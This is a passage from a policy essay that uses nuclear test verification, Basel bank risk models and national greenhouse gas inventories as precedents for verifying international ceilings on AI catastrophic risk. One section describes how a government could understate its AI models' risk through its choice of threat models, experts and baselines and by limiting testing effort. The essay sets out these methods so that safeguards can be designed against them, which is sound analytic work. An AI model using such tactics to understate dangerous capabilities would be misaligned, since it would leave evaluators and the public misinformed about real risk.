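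The protocol also defined a test, counting two or more explosions as one if they occurred within a tenth of a second and inside a circle 2 kilometres across (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). Without such a rule, a country could have stayed under the limit by dividing a large explosion into several smaller ones. A cap on the risk from each AI model would leave a similar loophole, because the risk could be split across several models.

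According to the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after it was signed. The Semipalatinsk site closed the following year, so there was little chance to see how well the new protocol worked there.

### What an AI agreement would lack

The yield of a nuclear test was a physical quantity, and instruments close to the explosion could measure it well enough to check estimates made from a distance. No comparable measurement exists for the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99 per cent. At 1 in 10,000 it would be 99.9 per cent, so a decade without a catastrophe would do almost nothing to show which estimate was right.

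Two states could compare test scores much as the two teams compared yields, but they would still have to convert the scores into a probability of harm. The curve in the SaferAI cyberattack study plays the same role as the Nevada formula. If experts built it around one country's models and attackers and then applied it to another's, it could be wrong in the same way, and there would be no calibration explosion to correct it.

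Reciprocal access also helped. The United States and the Soviet Union both had test sites to open, so each got something in return. CORRTEX and seismic stations measured the size of an explosion from outside the weapon. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that another method, analysing radioactive debris, could require sensitive information about the weapon's design. The United States and China have no comparable arrangement for testing each other's frontier models.

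The timing probably owes more to political will than to science. Much of the evidence for the correction existed by the early 1970s, but the dispute went on until the two leaders wanted an agreement. On the day of the Nevada test, President Reagan presented the experiment as a way to help the two countries agree on verification (Reagan Library, 1988). A participant quoted in *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, credited the experiment with building trust step by step, although participants have reason to rate it highly. The two powers had also kept to the 150-kiloton limit, or close to it, for 12 years, so neither had to give up anything new. States have not yet agreed on a ceiling for AI.

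States could avoid the mistake of the 1974 treaty, which delayed the exchange of calibration data until ratification. A treaty on AI could require joint tests and shared results from the day it is signed, so that legislators have some evidence about the measurements before they vote.

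## Bank capital rules and the banks' own risk models

American and Soviet seismologists estimated the size of each other's explosions, whereas under the international rules on bank capital, large banks estimate the risk of their own loans. They all put their estimates into the same formula, and a lower estimate lets a bank operate with less of its shareholders' money. Banking therefore offers a long record of what happens when states agree on a method but leave the inputs to people with a stake in the result.

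### From a loan to a capital ratio

The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors. They require each bank to hold a minimum amount of capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. The Committee's first agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into a few groups and gave each group a fixed risk weight, from 0 per cent for cash to 100 per cent for an ordinary company loan. A bank multiplied the value of each asset by its weight and added up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. Its capital had to equal at least 8 per cent of that total.

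Under fixed weights, a loan to a struggling company needs no more capital than a loan to a sound one but earns more interest, which tempts banks to make riskier loans. To remove that temptation, the Committee's second agreement, Basel II, let banks use their own risk estimates if the national supervisor approved their models. A bank estimates each borrower's probability of default, the chance of failing to pay within a year. Banks using the advanced version of this approach also estimate how much the borrower would owe at default and the loss given default, which is the share of that debt the bank would lose. The Committee's formula turns these figures into a risk weight.

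*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), by Plosser and Santos of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the weights for a three-year company loan on which the bank would lose 35 per cent in a default. The table applies them to a loan of $100 million.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated yearly probability of default | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Risk weight | 90% | 75% |
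| Risk-weighted value of the loan | $90 million | $75 million |
| Capital needed at 8 per cent | $7.2 million | $6 million |
| Capital ratio if the bank holds $7.5 million against the loan | 8.3% | 10% |

Bank B's estimate is a little over half of Bank A's, so Bank B needs a sixth less capital. The reduction is larger for safe borrowers, because the formula's curve is steep at low probabilities and flatter at high ones. Both estimates are plausible, and the loan's outcome will not show which was better, since the borrower will either default or not.

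### Thirty-two banks and the same borrowers

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports a test of how much banks differ when they assess the same borrowers. In the test, 32 large banking groups from 13 jurisdictions received a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each group reported its estimates for the borrowers to which it was exposed.

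The banks mostly agreed on which of two borrowers was riskier but differed on how risky each one was, much like the teams that assessed the ammonia plant. They disagreed most about governments, which rarely default. For many governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of the loss in a default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Many banks had so little data that they gave almost every borrower in a group the same loss figure, and that figure varied from bank to bank.

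| Borrowers | Spread of risk weights across banks (standard deviation, relative to the median) | Spread if all banks used the median loss given default |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 110% | 31% |
| Banks | 43% | 24% |
| Companies | 22% | 14% |

Using the median probability of default instead would have reduced the spread by less in every group.

To estimate the effect on capital, the Committee assumed that every bank reported a capital ratio of 10 per cent and recalculated the ratios with the median risk weights. One bank's ratio fell to 7.8 per cent, below the 8 per cent minimum, and another's rose to 11.8 per cent. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio changed by less than one percentage point. The calculation adjusted only the risk weights on lending to governments, banks and companies, which made up about 40 per cent of the participants' risk-weighted assets for credit. The effect would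 be larger if banks differed as much on mortgages and other loans.

In a separate analysis of more than 100 banks, the Committee found that up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights came from real differences in what the banks owned. The rest came from differences in the practices of banks and their supervisors.

Some banks tended to give lower default probabilities to borrowers from their own region, a finding directly relevant to states. The Committee could not tell whether these banks knew the borrowers better or were too generous to them, because nobody knows the true level of risk.

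### Signs that banks shade their estimates

To find out whether low estimates were deliberate, economists compared banks that had more to gain from them with banks that had less. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the gradual introduction of Basel II in Germany. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in their data adopted their own models, and supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time. For several years, a bank's own estimates could therefore determine its capital for some loans but not others.

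Behn and colleagues compared the default probabilities that banks estimated for the same company in the same year. The estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they were used to set capital requirements, which reduced the capital needed for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. More of these loans defaulted than the banks had estimated, while the estimates for the other loans showed no such bias. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, an increase of 76 per cent. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, so they seem to have known about the risk.

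The banks did not lower their risk estimates for existing loans when the new rules took effect, so a supervisor looking for sudden cuts would have found none. The errors were larger for loans made after the change. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it, and say their findings are not about outright fraud. Many of these banks ran more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, too many for a supervisor to check one by one.

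Plosser and Santos compared different banks' estimates of the same borrower's chance of default, using large American loans that several banks had made together. Their data cover 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. On average, one bank's estimates were 25 per cent below the median for the same loans, and another's were 69 per cent above it. Banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities. The gap between weakly and strongly capitalised banks reached one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by about a third.

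The weaker banks' estimates also explained less of the interest those banks charged, which suggests that the banks left relevant information out of them. The bias was larger for private companies, about which outsiders know less. It was also larger for risky borrowers, whereas Behn and colleagues found the most underestimation among safe ones. Both teams explain their results by the shape of the formula's curve. A small cut to the risk estimate saves a lot of capital on a safe loan, while a risky loan needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. If the incentive can explain either pattern, neither pattern is strong evidence for it. The link with weak capital is better evidence because both studies found it.

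Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010. After supervisors approved a bank's models, its risk-weighted assets fell on average from 51.5 to 48.6 per cent of total assets. For the average bank, this raised the capital ratio from 10.57 to 11.21 per cent without any new capital.

Mariathasan and Merrouche conclude that manipulation explains part of the fall, though banks might also have moved into safer assets, measured risk more accurately or made honest mistakes. They found that the fall was concentrated among weakly capitalised banks, smaller in countries with strong external audits, and larger where supervisors had many model-using banks to watch. Among banks that later failed or needed rescue, those on fixed weights reported rising risk beforehand, while weakly capitalised ones with their own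 models reported falling risk. This evidence is indirect, and when they controlled for detailed types of loan, which left only 148 yearly observations, the average effect was no longer statistically significant in one version of the test.

### When a different estimate is a better one

Some disagreement between banks' risk estimates is useful. A bank that is good at collecting debts will lose less when a borrower defaults, and lenders recover more through bankruptcy courts in some countries than in others. A low estimate of the loss can therefore be accurate for one bank and wrong for another. This is a weaker reason for banks to disagree about the probability of default, which concerns only the borrower and should be about the same whoever lends the money.

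Committee staff visited 12 of the 32 banks and found ordinary explanations for some of the outliers. Some banks had applied data on medium-sized firms to very large ones. Others had used judgement to adjust their figures because they had few records of their own. The Committee also warned that identical practices could make the financial system less stable, because banks that measure risk the same way may react to bad news the same way.

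The fall in risk weights was partly intended. Supervisors had set the formula so that banks that paid for better models would, on average, have slightly lower capital requirements. Better measurement should also have made risk weights vary more between banks, because their real risks differ. *Back to the roots of internal credit risk models*, a working paper on 52 listed banks in 14 European countries, reports that average risk weights instead fell and became more similar after the banks adopted their own models.

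### Floors under the estimates

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Committee blamed the models' complexity, the difficulty of comparing their results and the impossibility of modelling some assets reliably, according to a summary by Third World Network, an advocacy organisation. In December 2017 it let banks keep using the models, but not for shares. According to the consultancy KPMG (2017), banks could still estimate the probability of default on loans to other banks and to companies with revenues above €500 million, but had to use the loss given default set by the rules. Loss given default had caused most of the spread in the 2013 test.

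The Committee also set input floors, the lowest values a bank may enter. The floor for the probability that a company will default is 0.05 per cent, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Basel Committee finalises the Basel III agreements*.

The output floor applies to the final result. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* announced that a bank's risk-weighted assets under its own models may not be lower than 72.5 per cent of the figure under the standard approach, which uses fixed weights. Banks must also disclose the standard figure. Suppose a bank has $6 billion of capital and risk-weighted assets of $100 billion under the standard approach, but only $50 billion under its own models. The floor raises the figure it must use to $72.5 billion, which lowers its capital ratio from 12 per cent to 8.3 per cent.

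The floors would probably have prevented little of the understatement that Behn and colleagues found in Germany. The median default probability in their data was 0.38 per cent, far above the minimum of 0.05 per cent. For the loans still on the standard approach, the average risk weight was 61.6 per cent, and the formula would have given 59 per cent. Reducing 59 per cent by 17.5 per cent gives about 49 per cent, which is 79 per cent of the standard weight and so above the floor. This comparison is rough, because the output floor applies to a whole bank and the Committee has since revised the standard weights. It suggests that a floor limits how far banks can understate their risk but still lets them understate it substantially.

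The floor also penalizes honest banks. A bank that holds very safe loans gets the same minimum as one that has understated its risk, so it has less reason to choose safe borrowers once it reaches the floor.

States have been slow to apply the reforms. The 2017 plan raised the output floor from 50 per cent in 2022 to 72.5 per cent in 2027. The Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* notes that countries could cap the resulting increase in a bank's risk-weighted assets at 25 per cent until 2027. In the example, that cap would keep the bank's ratio at 9.6 per cent.

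The EU began applying its version in January 2025, and the floor is due to reach its full level there in 2030. EU banks must now calculate standard figures even if they use their own models, as a bank-industry reply notes in *Response to discussion on the simplification and assessment of the credit risk*, a document from a European Banking Authority consultation. In January 2025, Britain's regulator decided to delay its version until January 2027.

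In the United States, the banking agencies welcomed the 2017 reforms and promised to consider how to apply them, the law firm Davis Polk (2017) reported. They proposed rules in 2023, banks fought them, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision said the agencies would rewrite them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had already set a stricter limit, which bars large banks from using their models to go below the standard requirement.

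Early results from Europe are modest. In its 2024 review of banks' models, the European Banking Authority found that credit risk weights varied about as much as they had a year earlier, though the variation had narrowed over a longer period for some types of loan.

### How a state could bend an AI estimate

A government that wanted a low risk estimate for its own AI models could get one without falsifying anything. It could leave out the threat models in which those systems help attackers most, arguing that the evidence is thin. It could nominate experts who already doubt that AI is dangerous. It could also use the most recent models as the baseline, so that a new model appears to add less risk.

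How much effort to put into testing would be the hardest choice for outsiders to notice. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent try. The chance that testers see it succeed at least once rises from 10 per cent with one try to 65 per cent with ten. Testers can also withhold useful tools or stop before they have found the best instructions, and each decision has an innocent explanation, such as cost or time.

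Suppose a neutral team would estimate a model's risk at 2 in 10,000 a year, twice an agreed ceiling of 1 in 10,000. If the government's choices of threats, experts, baseline and testing effort each lower the estimate by 30 per cent, the effects multiply and the estimate falls to about 0.5 in 10,000, half the ceiling. Each choice might pass a review on its own, just as the German supervisors approved the banks' models one group at a time.

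A state would also be harder to restrain than a bank. A bank's supervisor can refuse to approve its risk model, but no authority stands above the governments in a treaty. A government that wants its AI companies to succeed would be both the supervisor and an interested party, and it would have reason to exaggerate the risk of a rival's AI models. Some differences between governments' estimates would still be honest, because a developer's home government may have seen test results and safeguards that others have not.

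The bank studies suggest ways to look for bias. Plosser and Santos could compare banks' estimates because several banks had lent to the same borrower. Analysts could compare states' estimates in the same way if every national team assessed the same reference model. They could then check whether the states closest to their ceiling report the lowest figures. They could also repeat the German comparison if each institute recorded its estimates for a year or two before the ceiling took effect. Since the German banks did not change their old estimates, analysts would have to look mainly at models released after that date.

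### Which Basel remedies carry over

Input floors would be the easiest remedy to adopt. States could agree on a minimum set of tools and minimum numbers of test attempts and attackers per year. They could also limit how far a developer's safeguards can lower an estimate. A government could then use figures more cautious than these limits, but not less cautious. The limits would need regular revision, since ten attempts may be enough for one generation of models and too few for the next.

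An output floor needs a standard approach to compare with, and AI has none. From 1988, the Committee had all banks apply the same crude table of risk weights, and only later let them use their own models instead. States could start with a similar table that assigns each AI model a risk figure based on its scores on agreed tests and how its developer releases it. The figures would be rough, but two governments assessing the same model would get the same result.

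A floor of 72.5 per cent would make little sense for AI. On average, the 32 banks' capital ratios differed from the median-based ones by only 8 per cent, whereas the teams assessing the ammonia plant still differed by factors of 10 to 100 or more after sharing assumptions. If states' estimates vary as much as the teams' did, a floor close to the standard figure would override most of them, and the table would in effect become the method. A floor at one-tenth of the standard figure would leave room for real disagreement and still stop a state from reporting one-thousandth of it.

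The Committee's decision to stop banks from making some estimates themselves is harder to copy. It did so partly because some losses are too rare to model reliably, which is also true of every AI catastrophe. Applied strictly, the same reasoning would mean that states could use only the common table, at least for the probability of the largest disasters, and would have to negotiate that probability directly. They could keep their own estimates for quantities they can measure, such as how often a model completes a step in an attack.

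Bank supervisors can also check models against experience. Under the German rules, banks had to validate their models every year and adjust them if defaults did not match the estimates. These checks would work for common events such as ordinary cybercrime, but not for disasters that have never happened. Reviewers from other countries, like those who check national greenhouse gas inventories, could partly make up for this. Evidence from external audits suggests that outside scrutiny reduces the shading of estimates, although auditors who can demand a bank's records have far more power than foreign reviewers would.

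States could copy the disclosure rule first. Each government would publish its own estimate alongside the figure from the common table and explain any large gap. They could do this without agreeing on a floor, and the reported gaps would help them decide where to set one.

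## National greenhouse gas inventories

Governments estimate their own greenhouse gas emissions and, like the banks, have a reason to prefer low figures, because the totals count towards their climate targets. But unlike the banks, they use methods that scientists from many countries wrote together, and they let foreign experts check the results.

A national inventory is a yearly account of the greenhouse gases that human activity in a country releases into the air and removes from it, for example by planting forests. The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the parent treaty of the later climate agreements, requires its members to publish inventories using comparable methods.

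The methods come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, which published its first guidelines in 1995 and revised them in 1996. According to its primer on the 2006 edition (IPCC, 2008), governments and international organisations nominated the more than 250 authors. Experts reviewed the draft once on their own and once with governments, and the reviews produced over 6,000 comments. The IPCC adopted the text in April 2006. States that wanted a shared method for AI risk would probably need a similar process, because officials find it harder to reject a method that their own experts helped to write.

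### How a country calculates its total

Most of an inventory consists of one multiplication, repeated for each source of emissions:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data measure how much of an activity takes place, and the emission factor is the amount of gas each unit of that activity releases. If a country burns 10 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2), coal adds about 24 million tonnes to the country's total emissions.

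The guidelines also set rules for which country counts an emission. CO2 from road vehicles counts where the driver bought the fuel, so someone who fills up in Luxembourg and drives across France adds to Luxembourg's total. Countries report emissions from international shipping and flights separately from their national totals. AI risks that cross borders could similarly be left out of every country's total.

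Countries differ greatly in how much data they have, so the IPCC offers three levels of detail, called tiers. At Tier 1, a country multiplies easily available statistics by default factors from the IPCC's guidelines. Tier 2 requires factors based on the country's own data, and Tier 3 usually involves detailed modelling. The IPCC designed the tiers so that countries can add up detailed estimates to a common level and compare them with other countries' estimates.

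Countries should normally use Tier 2 or 3 for key categories, the guidelines' term for the sources that most affect the total, its trend or its uncertainty. They may use a simpler method if Tier 2 or 3 would cost too much.

### One herd at two tiers

Cows release methane as they digest their feed. At Tier 1, a country multiplies its number of cows by a default factor. At Tier 2, it calculates the factor from what its cows eat:

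methane per cow per year (kg) = daily feed energy × share of that energy lost as methane × 365 / 55.65

Feed energy is in megajoules, and 55.65 is the number of megajoules in a kilogram of methane. The table applies the formula to an invented herd of one million dairy cows. The inputs come from *Revised methane emissions factors and spatially distributed annual carbon fluxes*, which lists the IPCC's 2006 default values for North America beside newer American data.

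| | Tier 1 (default values) | Tier 2 (American data) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed energy per cow per day | 301.7 MJ | 403.2 MJ |
| Share lost as methane | 6.5% | 6% |
| Methane per cow per year | 129 kg | 159 kg |
| Methane from the herd per year | 129,000 tonnes | 159,000 tonnes |

The Tier 2 estimate is 23 per cent higher for the same herd. American cows eat about a third more than the default assumes, which outweighs the smaller share of energy they lose as methane. A government whose cows eat more than the default assumes therefore has a reason to stay at Tier 1. But a Tier 1 total depends only on the number of cows, so it would not fall if farmers cut methane by changing the feed.

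Changing tiers can also distort the trend. Suppose the country had 1.1 million cows in 1990. With the default factor for both years, its methane emissions have fallen by 9 per cent. If it used the default for 1990 and the American factor for today, they would appear to have risen by 12 per cent.

The IPCC sets five principles for national inventories. For consistency, a country that changes its method should recalculate earlier years, so that differences between years reflect real changes in emissions. Transparency means documenting the inventory well enough for others to understand how the country compiled it. Completeness means covering every source and gas, or explaining what is missing. Comparability means using the same categories and reporting tables as other countries. Accuracy means that estimates are neither too high nor too low, as far as anyone can judge.

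Accuracy and comparability can conflict. A country that moves to Tier 2 gets a better estimate of emissions from its own cows, but its figure becomes harder to compare with that of a neighbour still using default factors. The IPCC accepts this and insists on common categories and clear records instead of identical emission factors.

### What foreign reviewers can do

The UNFCCC secretariat selects review teams from experts nominated by governments and international organisations. Nobody reviews their own country. Two lead reviewers run each team, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. According to UNFCCC (2026), the lead reviewers' duties include making sure that reviews are objective and treat countries consistently.

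Reviewers can ask for data, calculations and explanations. According to the GHG Institute's *Highlights from IPCC Good Practice Guidance*, part of a training course for reviewers, a country may use Tier 1 for a major group of animals if it lacks the data for a better method, but it should show that it is collecting them. The GHG Institute also tells reviewers to check whether the animals' weight, feed and milk production resemble those behind the default factor. In the example, they would notice that the default assumes 8,400 kilograms of milk per cow per year, while American cows gave about 9,700.

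Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set emission targets for developed countries, reviewers could also change a country's figure. If an estimate was incomplete or did not follow the guidelines, they first asked the country to correct it. If the country did not, they could substitute their own estimate, which they made cautious so that the country would not benefit from poor data. In the example, replacing 129 kilograms with 159 would add 30,000 tonnes of methane to the country's total.

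Reviews under the Kyoto Protocol were detailed and could have serious consequences. The review of the Netherlands, UNFCCC (2007), has 167 numbered paragraphs of technical assessment. In 2008 the protocol's compliance committee suspended Greece from emissions trading for about seven months after reviewers questioned whether the country's system for compiling inventories still worked properly.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended this kind of review to developing countries, whose reports had previously received a lighter check. Its members had to submit their first biennial transparency reports by the end of 2024. These cover each country's emissions and its progress towards its own climate target, and developed countries must also report the support they give to poorer ones.

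Reviewers under the Paris Agreement cannot replace a country's figures. They list areas for improvement, but they may not judge whether a target is ambitious enough or question a developing country's decision to use the more flexible rules available to it. After the review, other governments can question the country in a public session. Andorra, Panama and Guyana went first, in June 2025. More countries take part in this system than in Kyoto's, partly because its requirements are less demanding.

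### Reports, reviews and the American withdrawal

UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter* (2025) reports that 88 countries submitted their biennial transparency reports by the December 2024 deadline and another 22 did so by the end of September 2025. Transparency Partnership's *Topic 1.1. Transparency Outlook* later gave a total of 130 reports, 88 of them from developing countries. About a third of the Paris Agreement's members had still not submitted one.

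Few of the missing countries had broken the rules, because the least developed countries and small island states may report at their own discretion. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, 14 countries had still not submitted everything required of them. The second round of reports is due by 31 December 2026.

The reviewers are behind. More than 300 experts completed 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency*. That left about 80 of the 130 reports to review in the year the second round was due. The Transparency Partnership listed 32 reviews for the first three months of 2026. Training may not be the main obstacle, since Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025) reported that 1,700 reviewers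 had qualified by June 2025.

UNFCCC (2026) counted 16 review reports on developing countries published in the year to 31 May 2026. Each report lists improvements for one country to make, and the reviewers do not grade inventories, so even taken together the reports cannot show how far countries as a group understate or overstate their emissions.

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, the same month President Trump ordered it out of the 1992 UN climate convention and the IPCC. Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg (2026), in *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*, report that it would be the first country to leave the convention, and that Trump's power to withdraw without Congress is legally unclear because the Senate approved the treaty in 1992. The administration had already skipped its latest annual inventory. More than 190 other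 countries remain (AP, *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world*, 2026).

Others can still estimate American emissions. A UN report found that the United States was the only major economy whose emissions rose sharply in 2025 (KJZZ, *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution*, 2026). The American government said it disagreed with the report's analysis and conclusions.

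Outsiders can estimate American emissions because the method is public, and statistics on coal, oil and gas provide most of the activity data for CO2. Gases such as methane will be harder to estimate because they depend more on national data, and no review team will be able to question American officials about their figures. If a state left an agreement on AI risk, outsiders would lose more information, because public statistics do not include developers' test results.

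### Targets first, counting rules later

The Kyoto negotiators agreed their targets before they had finished deciding what counted towards them. IPCC guidelines already existed in 1997, when developed countries promised to cut their combined emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. Under the protocol text on the legal site Lawreader, countries could count only some changes in forests, mainly those from planting new forests, replanting old ones and clearing them. Article 3.4 left later talks to decide whether other activities, such as managing existing forests, would also count.

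Countries settled the question in 2001, in Bonn in July and Marrakesh in November. By then every government could work out how each proposed rule would affect its own target. The United States had rejected the Kyoto Protocol that spring. The protocol could take effect only if developed countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 CO2 emissions ratified it, so it could hardly do so without countries such as Russia and Japan.

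The final rules let countries count managed forests up to national limits, which the UNFCCC's *Land use, land-use change and forestry* (2001) lists in tonnes of carbon. One tonne of carbon corresponds to about 3.67 tonnes of CO2.

| Country | Limit in million tonnes of carbon a year | Equivalent in CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 17.63, then 33 | 65, then 121 |
| Japan | 13 | 48 |
| Canada | 12 | 44 |
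| Germany | 1.24 | 4.5 |
| France | 0.88 | 3.2 |
| United Kingdom | 0.37 | 1.4 |

Russia's forest limit nearly doubled at the Marrakesh conference after its government asked for a higher figure. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level of roughly 600 million tonnes, a cut of about 36 million tonnes. Its forest limit was larger than this cut, but Canada would still have had to stop its emissions from growing. In the end it chose not to count its managed forests and withdrew from the protocol.

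*Evaluating the Bonn–Marrakesh agreement*, by den Elzen and de Moor, calculates that the forest decisions would leave the emissions of the remaining developed countries about half a per cent below their base-year level, instead of more than 4 per cent below. This treats the forest credits as a way to avoid cutting emissions. Their earlier analysis, *The Bonn Agreement and Marrakesh Accords* (2001), notes that the total is still more than 4 per cent below if the carbon that forests absorb counts as a reduction. The effect on the climate therefore depends on whether the trees would have absorbed that carbon anyway. *Analyzing the Kyoto Protocol under the Marrakesh Accords*, also by den Elzen and de Moor, concludes that the American withdrawal weakened the protocol far more than the forest rules did.

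The Kyoto Protocol also let countries whose land was a net source of emissions in 1990 add their deforestation emissions to their base year. Australia's target already allowed it to emit 8 per cent more than in its base year, and den Elzen and de Moor calculated that this rule raised the allowance to 26 per cent above its 1990 emissions. Because most of these accounting choices were made after the targets were set, governments could use them to loosen the targets without renegotiating. States that agreed a ceiling on AI risk before agreeing the rules for estimating it could loosen the ceiling in the same way.

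The 2001 rules limited some choices. Each country had to define a forest using a minimum tree cover between 10 and 30 per cent, a minimum area between 0.05 and 1 hectare and a minimum tree height between 2 and 5 metres. It could not change its definition during the target period. A government that chose 30 per cent could clear a wood with 20 per cent tree cover without reporting deforestation, but it would also get no credit for planting such a wood.

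### Eight billion tonnes of disagreement about land

The Marrakesh negotiators also wanted to exclude forest growth that people had not deliberately caused. Trees grow faster when the air contains more CO2, and a forest planted decades ago keeps absorbing carbon whatever its present owner does. Nobody had a reliable way to separate these effects from those of good management. The negotiators therefore used an 85 per cent discount as a guide when they set the national limits, and asked the IPCC to develop a method for separating them.

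National forest surveys show how much trees have grown but not why. The IPCC's 2006 guidelines avoid this problem by treating all emissions and removals on managed land as caused by humans. Managed land is land where people have intervened for production, ecological or social purposes, and each country draws its own boundaries. *The LULUCF Data Hub* (Melo, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States counts 97 per cent of its forest as managed, Russia 82 per cent, Canada 62 per cent and Brazil about half, including protected indigenous lands in the Amazon.

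Global modellers define human emissions more narrowly than national inventories do. The Global Carbon Budget, a yearly scientific assessment, counts the direct effects of clearing, logging and replanting, but treats the extra growth caused by rising CO2 in the air as natural. Suppose that extra growth absorbs 100 million tonnes of CO2 a year in a country's forests. The modellers would attribute none of it to people, while the country's inventory would include all of it if the country counts all its forest as managed, or 50 million tonnes if it counts half and the growth is spread evenly.

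Worldwide, these differences add up to a gap of 8.1 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, according to the latest estimate, by Melo and colleagues. Inventories show land absorbing an average of 3.4 billion tonnes a year between 2001 and 2023, while the Global Carbon Budget shows land use releasing 4.7 billion. An IPCC expert meeting in 2024 had put the gap at 6 to 7 billion tonnes, or about 15 per cent of global CO2 emissions. A 2025 commentary led by Giacomo Grassi of the European Commission's research centre put it at 7 billion, as reported in LMU's *Scientists highlight mismatch in land-use emissions estimates* (2025).

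The gap could mislead governments about how much they still have to do. If the world's inventories added up to zero and the gap stayed the same size, the modellers would still count about 8 billion tonnes of human emissions a year. The gap has already affected the Global Stocktake, the Paris Agreement's collective review of progress. According to IAMC's *Land remains a blind spot in tracking progress under the Paris Agreement* (2025), the review did not explicitly consider countries' land targets because the data were not comparable.

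The disagreement shrinks to 1.8 billion tonnes when researchers convert the modellers' results to the inventories' definitions, mainly by adding the extra growth on managed land. Neither side has to change its method. Melo and colleagues made a similar adjustment to satellite-based estimates, which cover all forests. Counting only managed forest lowered the estimated absorption from 5.8 billion to 3.5 billion tonnes a year, close to the inventories' 3.2 billion.

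The closer match shows that much of the dispute was about definitions. It does not show that the inventories measure forests correctly, because the translation relies partly on the countries' own information about which forests they manage. In 19 countries, at least one translated estimate still differs from the inventory by more than 100 million tonnes a year. Melo and colleagues recommend investigating these cases.

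### A similar system for AI risk

States could copy the tiers. A country with few testers could use agreed default values for quantities such as the number of attackers or the uplift from a model with a given test score. A country with better evidence could use its own values if it documented them and let foreign experts ask questions. The rule on key categories would matter most. If one threat model made up most of a country's estimated risk, the country would have to study it in detail and could not choose the default simply because it gave a lower figure.

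States could also adopt the inventory rule of recalculating earlier estimates when the method changes. When testers replace an old set of tasks with a harder one, a model's estimated risk may change even though the model has not. Testing older models again with the new tasks would show how much of the change came from the method, but only if developers kept those models available.

Default values for AI risk would be much less reliable than the IPCC's defaults for emissions, because researchers can measure a cow's methane in a sealed chamber but would have to rely largely on expert judgement to estimate an attacker's chance of success.

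The timetable would also be too slow for AI, as with the ammonia exercise. A report under the Paris Agreement normally covers emissions up to about two years before its submission, and the review follows months later.

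## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

The IPCC's scientists wrote the rules for greenhouse gas inventories, but the IPCC is better known for its assessment reports, which summarise what researchers know about climate change. The International AI Safety Report, first published in 2024, and a United Nations panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, are similar publications on AI. They give governments a common account of the risks but do not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

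### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the report at the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, has chaired it from the start. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, followed by two shorter updates that autumn. The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), in time for a summit in India.

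In that edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a process in which more than 30 writers draft the text and outside specialists review the early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior researchers, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept, and the chair has ultimate responsibility.

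Governments can therefore comment on the report through their nominees, but they do not approve it, so nominating a panel member does not mean that a state has agreed to the contents. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, or even of the chair.

Most disagreements appear in the text itself. Bengio and colleagues explain, for example, that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those AI destroys, while others expect lower employment and wages. Panel members could also register a dissent from the 2024 interim version. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Irish member did so, worried that its tone was "excessively negative".

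### What changed in the second edition

Thirty countries nominated panel members for the 2025 edition and 29 for the 2026 edition. The United States backed the 2025 edition but declined to back the 2026 one, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. China, Britain, India and the EU took part.

The American absence matters because American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world, according to figures cited by the UN's new panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The report probably lost little information as a result, since it relies on published research. Researchers at American universities still helped to write it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers.

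Bengio and colleagues also limited the second edition to risks that arise from the most capable general-purpose AI, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. This narrower scope brings the report closer to what a ceiling on catastrophic risk would need. The new edition also includes forecasts of AI capabilities, made with the Forecasting Research Institute, and scenarios for 2030 from the OECD.

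### What it offers a common method

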